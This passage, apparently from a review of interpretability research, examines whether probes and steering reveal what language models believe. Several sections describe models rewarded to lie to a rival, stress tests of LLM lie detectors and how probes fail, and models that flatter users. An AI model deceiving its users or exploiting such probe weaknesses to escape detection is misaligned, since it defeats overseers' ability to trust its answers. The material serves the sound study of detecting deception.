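Haller and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge in a shallow form tied to familiar phrasing. The evidence fits that conclusion, but it also fits a simpler explanation for the typo results, that a badly garbled sentence may no longer convey the claim. Failing to understand a sentence doesn't imply lacking the belief it was meant to express. When the researchers asked the models directly whether each statement was true, the models' own answers also got worse, somewhat faster than the probes did.

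Poulis and colleagues kept the wording clean but made the task harder. A probe trained on single facts about cities transferred well, in the later layers, to negated facts and to two facts joined by "and", but it did badly on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. This was partly due to the probe's training: a probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Performance declined similarly in arithmetic. Results were strong on sums with one operation, but a probe trained on sums with two operations had AUROCs below 0.65 on sums with three.

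Instructions also changed the truth directions. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and found that, for simple facts, the new truth direction was almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. At some layers, probes trained on one version failed on the other. However, adding the question improved transfer between tasks. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic scored 0.96 on simple facts with the question, but transferred weakly without it. One explanation is that the model only works out whether a statement is true when something in the prompt makes that useful. If so, failing to find a representation of belief using bare statements would be weak evidence that the model has no belief about them.

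### Truth and the expected answer

People usually want true answers from a language model, so in most training data the true answer is also the expected one. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls it perfect aliasing when two labels, such as "true" and "expected", always agree. He studied it with a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival.

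On ally trials, the true bit and the expected answer have the same labels, so training a probe on one is the same as training it on the other. On rival trials the labels are opposite, so if the probe's AUROC for truth is a, its AUROC for the expected answer is 1 − a.

Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma model for playing the game until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials then scored 0.006 for truth on rival trials, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. A score below chance can therefore come from the choice of training examples, and doesn't by itself show that the model learned to hide the truth from its own activations. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the second probe had about twice as much data. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have read a leftover copy of the prompt.

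von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the same kind of mix-up in eight published probes. They had three models answer questions in the role of characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and then placed both the character's false answer and the ordinary true answer after the same character prompt. They also built three tests in which truth runs against one rival property:

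- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so the model finds the false answer more probable.
- Persona belief: the model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as 7 × 6 = 13, with no instruction to say so.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the right answer comes in round ones. For 7 + 6, the choices are "(13)" and "[11]".

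The AUROCs below are for Llama 3.3 70B. They show how well each probe ranked true answers above false ones.

| Training data | Character prompts | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompts | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
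| New probe: statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one test, and nearly all failed the compliance test. Those probes consistently scored an incorrect sum in the requested brackets higher than a correct sum in the wrong brackets.

Von Klinski and colleagues added yes-or-no questions to the new probe's training data, with an instruction to answer incorrectly. They inserted both answers and labelled each by whether it was correct, so the correct answer in these examples went against the instruction and was improbable. They acknowledge that this makes the probe's perfect scores on likelihood and compliance unsurprising. The score with character prompts is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters.

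The most important coincidence still to rule out is between belief and truth. Von Klinski and colleagues wanted a probe for what the model believes in its normal role as an assistant, but they discarded every question the assistant got wrong, so its beliefs match the truth throughout their data. Separating the two requires questions that the model consistently gets wrong, on which a probe for belief should mark the model's wrong answer as true.

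### Training for transfer

Training on broader data can make probes less narrow. Ying and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2024), in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well. Bhandari and colleagues tried to make probes transfer from a single dataset by using their balanced "True" and "False" endings. Without any training on the two new datasets, their neural-network probes had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on one and 0.57 to 0.68 on the other, which contains questions about obscure people and things. These scores are better than chance but far too low to rely on for a single answer.

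The balancing may also remove less than it seems to. If right answers tend to be short, balancing stops length alone from predicting the label, but length combined with "True" or "False" still predicts it, because "short and True" and "long and False" will usually be labelled 1. A neural network can learn such combinations. Bhandari and colleagues raise this possibility when they ask whether their probes extract a signal of correctness or learn the combination on their own.

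They also found that transfer can depend on parts of the activation that testing on familiar data would not reveal to be important. When they reduced Gemma's activations from 2,304 numbers to the 16 combinations of those numbers that varied most, the probe kept 72% of its advantage over chance on the original trivia questions but none of it on the questions about obscure things.

### Checks to run

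Before testing a probe on difficult cases, it helps to measure how well it scores on labels that have nothing to do with truth. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for this in 2019. A researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, trains the same kind of probe on those labels and compares the scores. If the probe does nearly as well on arbitrary labels, it is powerful enough to memorise them, and its score on the real labels is little evidence that the model represents the property. Shuffling the labels can also show how much choosing the best layer raises the score. When Vicidomini shuffled the labels and still chose the best layer, the average AUROC was 0.588, so the 0.938 from the true labels should be compared with that figure rather than with 0.5.

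A different control leaves out the activations and predicts the labels from simple features of the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls that score the floor. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the full input, and a probe's result is the share of the distance it covers:

share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If a probe explains 60% of the variation, the text alone explains 55% (the floor), and the ceiling is 90%, then the probe covers only 0.05/0.35, or 14%, of the gap between floor and ceiling. Garg applied such floors to four influential studies, including one on truth, and found that the text alone largely explained some of their results.

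A probe's score can drop because the ceiling has dropped. In an artificial statistical task, the score of Garg's probe fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on new data, but its share of the ceiling rose from 78% to 82%. The data had become less informative, while the representation was as good as before. The same might be true of some of Haller and colleagues' garbled sentences.

Keeping the probe fixed while changing the prompt also helps. Jayabahu tried 14 versions of an instruction on the same Llama model. When he trained a new probe for each version, the AUROC for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, but a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one version, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986, though both were perfect on ally trials. Most of the checks below need both a new probe, to test whether the information is there at all, and a fixed one, to test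 whether the same direction still carries it.

| Check | What to do | What counts against the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Write each fact in four forms, plain and negated, true and false | It ranks negated statements backwards or at random |
| Paraphrase | Reword or translate statements, and ask the model about each version | Its scores change where the model's answers stay the same |
| New domains | Train on one subject and test on others, including harder ones | It fails where a newly trained probe succeeds |
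| Control labels | Use arbitrary labels, and predict the real ones from the text alone | Either control does nearly as well |
| Truth against expectation | Reward or request false answers, and include the model's own consistent mistakes | It follows the instruction, or marks the model's mistakes as false |

A probe can pass several of these checks and still fail another. In Gemma 4, the probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for rival properties, but with the character prompts its AUROC was 0.171, well below the 0.5 expected by chance.

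## Testing whether the model acts on the representation

All the checks so far concern what a probe can read from the activations. A probe could pass them and still read something the model doesn't use. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain how this could happen with a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. The model's activations might contain only the list of moves so far. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello during training and use them to work out from that list what is on every square. It would then describe the board accurately even if the model had no representation of the board.

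Training can also make a model stop using a state for one output while it still uses that state for another. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial world with two hidden variables, then on a task in which only one of the variables affected which answers were right. After this second round, a linear readout recovered the other variable at 98% of the original level. To test whether the model's choices still depended on that variable, the researchers swapped inputs that differed only in it. The choices responded 15% as strongly as before, although the same network still used the variable to predict the next token.

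Neither the model's performance nor the size of the signal showed whether the model used the second variable. Models trained with another method earned the same reward, but their choices depended on that variable as much as ever. In some runs, the variable's share of the variation in the activations fell a thousandfold while most of the information remained readable. To find out whether a model uses a state, researchers have to change something and see what happens.

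### Steering

Suppose a probe seems to read a model's credence that a patient has kidney disease. A steering test has four steps:

1. Run the model on new patients without changing anything, and record its answers.
2. Run it again on the same patients, adding a vector along the probe's direction w to the activations at one layer and token.
3. Repeat this with the vector reversed, and at several sizes.
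4. Compare the answers with those from the first run and from control runs.

A sensible way to set the size is by its effect on the probe. If σ is the standard deviation of the probe's readings on ordinary inputs, this change raises the reading by exactly k standard deviations:

h′ = h + kσ · w / ‖w‖²

With w = (0, 2), σ = 2 and k = 3, the program adds (0, 3) to the activation, which raises the reading by 6. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) used shifts of three standard deviations in models that turn camera images and instructions into movements.

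If the state is a credence, steering should shift the stated risk, the screening decision and the bets together. Steering towards illness should also produce more "no" answers to "Is this patient healthy?", whereas a direction that merely favoured the word "yes" would produce fewer. Answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, should stay the same. If they change, the vector has probably just disrupted the model.

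Any large enough change to the activations can alter the output, so researchers need to compare the probe's direction with random directions of the same size. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model called OLMo towards or away from social events in stories. At the greatest strength, a random vector made social events 7.8 percentage points less common. Compared with that random vector, steering towards social events raised their frequency by 34 points and steering away lowered it by 25. Compared with no steering, the changes would be about 26 points up and 33 down.

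A single random direction is a weak basis for comparison, because another might have had a different effect. *Knocked Off Course* used twenty. If the probe's direction were no different from these, it would have the largest effect of the 21 only about 5% of the time. The experiment also included a positive control, which steered at the same token along the direction for the target's location, to test whether editing that token can change the movement at all. Without this control, a null result could mean that the researchers edited the wrong place.

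Null results are easy to over-interpret. In the game with the secret bit, Jayabahu had a probe that read the true bit perfectly, but steering along its direction never made the model tell a rival the truth in 1,000 trials at each vector size. If steering made the model tell the truth 0.3% of the time, 1,000 trials would still produce no truthful answers about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the real rate was probably below 0.3%. But the model had lied on every trial before steering, so the test could not have detected a push towards lying. The vectors were also small, at most 8.6% of the length of a typical activation.

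The choice of direction matters as well. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing one, including using the probe's own weights and taking the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers. Steering with them changed the outputs, but none consistently improved the model's success on new questions. One, trained by rewarding right answers, did no better on 12 new tasks than a random vector of the same size. These tests were small, but the result is common enough that failing to steer with a probe's direction is poor evidence that the model ignores the information. The probe may have learned a correlate of the property, or a direction that works well for detecting the property but poorly for changing it.

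### Erasure and patching

Erasure flattens the probe's reading instead of pushing it up or down. With m as the midpoint between the true and false averages, the change is:

h′ = h − [w · (h − m) / ‖w‖²] w

For w = (0, 2) and m = (1, 0), the activation (3, 1) becomes (3, 0). This probe now gives every activation the same reading, so it can't distinguish true statements from false ones. If the model also depends on the direction, its answers should get worse, or at least vary less from patient to patient.

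Random directions are again the usual control, but activations vary very little along most of them, so removing one may change almost nothing. A fairer control is to remove a direction along which activations vary about as much as they do along w. The researcher should also check that the model still answers unrelated questions normally.

If erasure has no effect, the model may have the same information elsewhere. Goldstein and Levinstein describe iterated nullspace projection, which partly addresses this problem by repeatedly removing the information that a probe can use. Even then, attention may bring the information back from tokens that the researcher didn't edit.

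Activation patching starts from two runs. Suppose the model puts one patient's risk at 60% after reading about an abnormal blood test, and another's at 10% after reading about a normal one. The researcher copies the activations at a chosen layer and token from the first run into the second, then lets the second run continue. The effect is the share of the gap that the copy closes:

effect = (patched answer − original answer) / (donor answer − original answer)

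If the second patient's risk rises to 50%, the effect is (50 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.8.

A steering vector can push activations into a region they never normally reach, whereas a patch uses a state that the model produced itself. The drawback is that patching copies everything that differs between the two runs, including the word "abnormal". At the last token of the final layer it copies the finished answer, so an effect of 1 there is guaranteed and shows nothing about belief. The researcher can narrow the test by copying only the part that lies along the probe's direction:

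h₂′ = h₂ + [w · (h₁ − h₂) / ‖w‖²] w

Copying between two patients with the same estimated risk makes a good control, because the answer should hardly change.

| Method | What a positive result supports | What a null result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Pushing activations along this direction is enough to shift the answer | The vector was too small, or the model uses another direction |
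| Erasure | The answer normally depends on something along this direction | The model has the information elsewhere or recovers it later |
| Patching | The copied activations carry something that separates the two answers | The difference lies at other tokens or layers |

A positive result from all three would still not show that the state is a belief, because a state that tracked what the user wanted to hear would also change the answers. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to steer the model in cases where they would produce different outputs, just as the probe's test data had to include cases where truth and expectation differed. Belief is harder to separate from acceptance this way, since both guide action.

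### Othello boards and the Eiffel Tower

The Othello experiment was an early success for this kind of test, and Goldstein and Levinstein use it as a case study. In this 2023 work, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Their probes read the contents of each square with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited the activations to change how the model represented a square, its predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the edited board.

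This largely answers the worry that the probe works out the board by itself, because such a probe wouldn't have shown the researchers how to change the model's moves. The researchers can also predict from the edited board which moves should become more likely, so general disruption is an implausible explanation. Later research suggested that the model also relied partly on a collection of rules of thumb.

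In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues edited weights instead of activations. In their best-known example, a change to one MLP layer made a GPT model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit worked in only one direction, so a prompt about Rome's landmarks would not bring up the tower. It could also fail when a prompt referred to the tower without naming it. In 2024 Roi Cohen and colleagues found more generally that editing a fact often failed to change the model's answers about other facts that depended on it.

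Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome would draw the obvious conclusions, so these edits seem to have changed an association between words more than a belief. The one-way failure is the weakest evidence for this, because unedited models can fail in the same way. Goldstein and Levinstein mention research on the "reversal curse", in which unedited models that had learned "A is B" failed on "B is A". The failure to carry over to dependent facts is stronger evidence, because drawing consequences is one of the four typical relations that define belief.

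### All four conditions in one study

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use together. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. In large models, the activations distinguished true from false statements well, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behaviour. Training the probes on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for individual heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their findings support attributing beliefs to language models on some standard philosophical accounts of belief.

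One set of methods did reasonably well on every condition, which is a good sign. The uniformity result needs the most caution, because the model may not use a direction that works on every subject, as Ying and colleagues' steering suggested. Finding that an intervention reliably changes behaviour is also weaker than finding that it changes behaviour in the way a different belief would.

### How much evidence stands behind an answer

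Most steering tests stop once the answer has changed. But a belief should also respond properly to whatever the model learns next, and Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested this with coin tosses. Someone who knows nothing else about a coin and has seen k heads in n tosses should expect heads on the next toss with this probability:

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

The predicted probability of heads is 0.5 after one head in two tosses, and also after 20 heads in 40. One more head raises the first prediction to 3/5 = 0.60 but the second only to 22/43 ≈ 0.51. Li and colleagues call the current prediction the content of the belief. The belief's weight is the number of new observations it counts for.

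To measure weight, they gave models evidence with a proportion π of heads, followed by m new tosses with a proportion κ of heads, and fitted this formula to the predictions:

prediction = c + aπ + Sκ

weight = m · a / S

Here a is how much the old evidence still contributes to the prediction, and S is how much the new evidence contributes. For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so a/S is 4 and the weight is 16 × 4 = 64.

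The nine models had between 8 and 397 billion parameters. The weight was between 20 and 53 when they read all 64 tosses written out, and between 9 and 151 when they read only a summary of the counts. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. In a more direct test on six of the models, Li and colleagues picked cases where the written-out tosses and the summary produced nearly identical estimates, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In five of the six models the two estimates moved apart, with one shifting 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other.

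The wording of the question also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B read a report from a fairly reliable source about the coin's chance of heads. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, the model didn't change its answer in response to any new evidence, but when asked how likely the next toss was to be heads, it gave the report as much weight as 54 observations. A rational observer would treat the two questions as the same.

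Li and colleagues then steered the models by adding a vector once, at the end of a record. The vector was the difference between the average activations for records with 75% heads and records with 25%. In both 8-billion-parameter models, this produced the same prediction as a real record would have. After 16 new tosses, the steered prediction kept at most 12% of its content in Llama and 24% in Qwen3-8B, while predictions from real records kept 42% and 43%. A passage of the same length about a town library left the steered prediction in place, so the new evidence caused the loss.

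The steering also affected mainly one kind of output. It changed what the two models expected as the next token in the sequence but barely changed their estimates when Li and colleagues asked about the coin, so anyone who had checked only the next token would have concluded that the steering had worked. In Llama, the estimates after steering in opposite directions differed by at most 0.005.

In a third model, Qwen3.8-27B, the steered prediction lasted, keeping 40% of its content after 16 tosses, compared with 29% for a real record. Three quarters of this model's layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to earlier tokens, which might explain why the prediction lasted, but the model is also newer and larger.

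The researchers could not find the weight in any one place in the model. When they steered the activations for a record of 8 tosses towards those for a record of 64, the weight was still only 2 to 5, compared with 17 to 21 for a real record of 64. They also patched activations from the end of a long record into a short one. In Qwen3.8-27B, this gave a weight of about 2, the same as a sham patch.

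Their explanation is that these models store an answer without the evidence for it, and estimate the amount of evidence from the text each time. A steered answer would then have no evidence supporting it. The results were consistent with this when models reasoned first and wrote down the counts. The weight was then between 58 and 67 for both forms of evidence, and the models used the written count even when it was wrong.

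Coin tosses are a narrow case, since a belief about the capital of Australia, for example, doesn't depend on a list of observations in the prompt. The coin-toss result is still a strong argument for adding contrary evidence after steering and comparing the model's response with its response when it formed the belief normally. The result also complicates the search for a credence, because Smolin and Wilder's single number z predicts what a strong model will answer now, but the model can respond very differently to the next piece of evidence in two conversations with the same z.

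### When the probe and the answer disagree

Sometimes a probe classifies a statement as false when the model answers that it is true. Some researchers have called this lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined how often that description fits. It compared the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with those of linear probes on three sets of questions, taking into account the confidence of both the models and the probes.

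The probes were more accurate than the model's answers on all three datasets. For GPT-J, the gap was under one percentage point on questions from web searches, 4.5 points on science questions and about 21 points on factual claims. But a confident, correct probe seldom contradicted a confident, wrong answer, except on the factual claims, where it did so often but also made many mistakes. In most disagreements, either the probe or the model was unsure.

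Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that when a probe gave a probability of 70%, it was right about 70% of the time. The probes were also trained on many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on such examples, its answers beat the probe's by 6.9% on the science questions and 4.0% on the factual claims. The probe was still ahead by 1.7% on the web-search questions.

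The probe and the model were also good at different questions. A weighted average of their probabilities was right on 90.5% of the science questions for GPT-J, compared with 88.6% for the probe and 84.1% for the model. If the probe had simply been reading what the model "really" thought, adding the model's answers shouldn't have helped. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two draw on partly separate routes to the answer. Today's models are far more capable and have more reason to mislead, so the proportions may have changed, but the possible explanations are the same:

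| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The model is lying | Both are confident, and the answer comes to match the probe when the reason to mislead goes away |
| The model doesn't use the state | The probe is accurate on varied tests, but changing the state never changes this answer |
| The probe is faulty | The model's decisions and its other answers fit what it said, and a better probe agrees with them |
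| The model is uncertain | The probe or the model is close to 50%, and repeating the question changes the answer |

Steering can provide further evidence of a lie. Suppose a model believes that the secret bit is 0 and tells its rival that it is 1. If a researcher steers the belief to 1, a model that is trying to mislead the rival should now say 0. If the represented belief had no effect on the answer, the model would still say 1. This test works only for lies that depend on what the model believes. A model that flatters the user repeats the user's opinion whatever it believes, so a better test in that case is to change the user's opinion and see whether the answer changes with it.

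If a probe's prediction differs from the model's answer, or the probe detects nothing, the probe may have the wrong design. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that ordinary linear probes performed close to chance at predicting a model's final answer from a single token in its written reasoning. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, succeeded. A researcher who used only the linear probes might have concluded that the model had not yet settled on an answer.

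Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that lying might also explain why models often answer differently when someone rephrases a question. The differing answers might come from stable beliefs combined with a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, rather than from a lack of stable beliefs. This explanation could account for any inconsistency unless it makes predictions. If the model is trying to please the user, its answers should change when the user's apparent wishes change and stay the same when only the wording changes.

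### Which evidence has the last word

These tests bear on a dispute about how to decide what a model believes if its behaviour and internals conflict. Goldstein and Levinstein compare two philosophical traditions. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain what it does. Representationalists hold that it also needs internal states that represent propositions and play the right causal role.

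Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models clearly have internal representations, but they are less sure that the models' behaviour is organised enough for them to have beliefs and desires. Coding agents make long plans and revise them when they fail, which is hard to describe without mentioning beliefs about the code. However, the goals come from the user's prompt, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to become easier for representationalists as researchers learn more about models' internals. That seems likely, because a liar and someone who is honestly mistaken can give identical answers for a long time, and researchers may be able to tell them apart sooner by looking inside. But Goldstein and Levinstein also ask whether a representation can count as a belief if it doesn't guide behaviour stably from one prompt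 to the next, so behaviour matters even to a representationalist.

The philosopher Schwitzgebel argues in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* that having a belief consists in having certain dispositions. On his view, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, refuse to wear them, recoil at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. What is inside doesn't matter, as in the case of Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer. A creature with insides just like ours but none of these dispositions would therefore lack the belief.

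His main argument is that we ascribe beliefs in order to know what people will do, feel and infer. Suppose some of our friends turned out to have a very different internal architecture, and we decided to say that they "schmelieve" things. We would soon need a third word for what they and the believers have in common, and that is the word we would use for this purpose. He answers the charge that this is unscientific by saying that psychologists study extraversion without defining it by its basis in the brain.

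Schwitzgebel thinks conscious experience is part of full belief, so for machines he proposes "belief*", which leaves out experience. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, relies on it when relevant, rarely denies it, draws the obvious conclusions, and keeps doing all this until it meets contrary evidence. In early 2025 he judged that models met this standard for common knowledge but not in general. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron and then cobalt in the same reply. Models have improved a lot since, and Smolin and Wilder found roughly the consistency that belief* requires, at least for risk estimates.

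A capable liar could show all the usual signs of believing something false. Schwitzgebel can answer this objection by saying that the liar's dispositions still differ from a sincere believer's, because it would act on the truth when it thought nobody was watching. He can also treat a probe as evidence about those hidden dispositions. In most cases, then, he and a representationalist would run the same experiments. They would disagree about a model whose answers were perfectly consistent but came from many separate mechanisms with no common state. Schwitzgebel would say that it believes*. Herrmann and Levinstein nearly agree. They allow that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation for a probe to detect.

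Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that finding a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state. To show that it isn't necessary, they imagine a speaker whose brain contains a module with all the rules of grammar but who normally talks using quick shortcuts. The module only occasionally checks and corrects the shortcuts. The speaker is still following the rules, but someone who looked inside while the speaker was talking would find only shortcuts. The checking could even happen outside the speaker's head, when other people correct the speaker.

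To argue against sufficiency, they consider a neuron in an image classifier. Researchers generate the picture that activates it most, see that it looks like a dog's snout and conclude that the neuron detects snouts. But the picture is only a pattern of pixels, and the researchers supplied the label. Likewise, if brain cells in a pattern shaped like Argentina were active whenever someone thought about Aristotle, it wouldn't follow that the person was thinking about Argentina.

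The first argument is a fair warning against concluding from a failed search that a model has no beliefs. It matters less for catching a lie, which requires knowing what is causing the model's current answer, whatever rules shaped its shortcuts during training. The second argument works well against labels based only on what activates a neuron, but less well against the Othello experiment, where labelling a state "this square is black" led to a correct prediction of how the moves would change. Cappelen and Dever accept that such findings can support conclusions about thought when combined with philosophical argument. For belief, much of that argument consists of specifying beforehand what the state should respond to and what effects it should have, so that the experiment can show that the label is wrong.

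## Trying the method where the belief is known in advance

When a search for an ordinary belief finds nothing, the model may lack the belief or the method may have failed, and it is often hard to tell which. Researchers can test the method on cases where they already know what it should find. They can use artificial data for which they can calculate the correct beliefs exactly with probability theory, stories that make a character's beliefs explicit, or models trained to believe something false.

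### Credences about a hidden cause

Suppose a machine prints 0s and 1s and is always in one of two hidden states, A or B. It prints 0 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B. After each symbol it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. An observer sees only the symbols and starts out thinking that A and B are equally likely. If the first symbol is 0, Bayes' rule gives:

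P(A now) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

The machine might then switch, so the observer should be a little less confident about the next step:

P(A next) = 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 ≈ 0.68

Researchers call such a machine a hidden Markov model, and the observer's probabilities for the hidden states a belief state. The observer repeats the two steps for each new symbol. After 0 and then 1, the probability that the machine is now in A is 0.38, but after 1 and then 0 it is 0.51, because the later symbol is better evidence of the current state. An internal state that recorded only the number of 0s and 1s would be the same in both cases, so it could not be a belief state.

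If b is the probability of A at the next step, the observer should expect a 0 with this probability:

P(next symbol is 0) = 0.8b + 0.3(1 − b) = 0.3 + 0.5b

With b = 0.68 this is 0.64. If a researcher steered the belief down to 0.28, the observer's belief after a single 1, the output should fall to 0.44. So the researcher knows which credence each sequence should produce and exactly how changing that credence should alter the output. Hardly any ordinary beliefs allow such precise predictions.

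*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) began this line of work. The researchers trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov models without showing them the hidden states. One of the hidden Markov models, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. Each of its belief states is a point in a triangle, and the points that an ideal observer passes through form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers used linear regression to predict the correct belief state from the 64 numbers in the network's final activation. The predictions reproduced the fractal, even when the regression used only 20% of the data. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

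The invented machine shows why this isn't conclusive. Its prediction for the next symbol is 0.3 + 0.5b, so any state that encodes the prediction also encodes the belief. Mess3 has much the same problem. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which prints two random bits followed by a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they don't. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but predicting the third requires remembering the first. Many of this process's 36 belief states differ only in what they imply about later symbols. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and the distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network evidently kept information that it didn't need to predict the next symbol.

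In this second network, no single layer contained the belief state. The regression succeeded only when it used the activations of all the layers together, so a researcher who tried one layer at a time would have missed the belief state. Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the same process exactly as an ideal observer would, but does not represent the belief state linearly at all. A linear probe would find no belief state in this transformer.

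### Reading the belief and changing it

Shai and colleagues didn't change the activations to check whether the networks used their belief states. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran this test on the original Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They steered the network towards chosen belief states and compared its new predictions with those that probability theory requires.

With the ordinary regression that Shai and colleagues had used, the probe recovered the belief state almost perfectly, with an average squared error of about 0.0001. But steering along the probe's directions barely changed the model's output, and the steered predictions had an average squared error of 0.214. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights, made the probe's error about 40 times larger but cut the error of the steered predictions to 0.002.

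Emneby and colleagues explain this with a formula for the weight that the probe gives to each of the main directions in which activations vary:

weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.3 with the belief, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty their weights are 0.3 and 10, so the probe depends mostly on a direction in which the activations hardly vary. With λ/n = 0.1 the weights become 0.27 and 0.01. Steering with the unpenalised probe mostly changes the activations along the second direction, and a tiny change there alters the probe's reading but hardly affects the network. In the Mess3 network, activations varied over 400 million times less along the unpenalised probe's directions than along the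 penalised one's.

The same thing happened with ordinary knowledge. Emneby and colleagues trained probes to read people's birth years from Llama-2-7B, then copied the part of the activation along the probe's direction from one person to another. With the unpenalised probe, the predicted decade was as far from the second person's as it was without the copying. The penalised probe cut the squared error by about half. This probably explains some of the failures to steer with a probe's direction, and it is easy to check.

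However, they chose the penalty by trying many values and keeping the one that steered best. This requires knowing what the output should be after steering, which researchers don't know when the belief is unknown. They could tune the penalty on facts whose effects are clear and then keep it fixed, but that value might not be the best one for an unknown belief.

### Closer to ordinary text

Hidden Markov models with three states and three symbols produce sequences very unlike English. To get closer to English, Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a Gemma model write ordinary-looking documents while steering it along one of eight directions arranged in a ring. Each direction stayed active for about 20 tokens on average before switching to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on 400,000 of these documents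 and tested whether it tracked the hidden direction.

A linear probe explained 49% of the variation in the ideal observer's belief state. Its best guess at the active direction was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing. This is a good result, given that the ideal observer had access to the Gemma model's own probabilities. But a second model, trained on documents in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring, did almost as well on the same test documents, at 41% and 52%. So most of the score requires only recognising the kind of text that came just before, and a smaller part reflects knowledge of how the hidden cause moves. The study didn't test whether the model used the information the probe read.

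Large pretrained models can learn to predict the output of an unfamiliar hidden Markov model from a prompt. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models long streams of symbols from 75 such processes. The models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer as the streams grew longer, but no single algorithm matched their behaviour in every setting. The researchers also trained a small transformer on one process, and it learned a shortcut. It attended mainly to recent symbols, and its output step was nearly identical to that of a predictor that used only the last eight.

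Someone could predict the invented machine quite well from recent symbols alone, since older symbols carry little information about its present state. So a model can make nearly ideal predictions without carrying a belief forward from one symbol to the next. On a functionalist view, it might still have the right credence, because a credence's functional role doesn't require a particular algorithm. Dai and colleagues also found information in early layers that later layers bypassed, so a probe on those early layers could detect a credence that doesn't affect the prediction.

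The design of transformers also affects what researchers should look for. The observer's formula updates the belief one symbol at a time, whereas attention combines information from many positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues adjusted the equations for ideal prediction to allow for this, which let them predict the attention patterns and the geometry of the intermediate representations in detail. A probe for the ideal belief state might therefore do badly in a middle layer that contains a distorted but predictable version of it.

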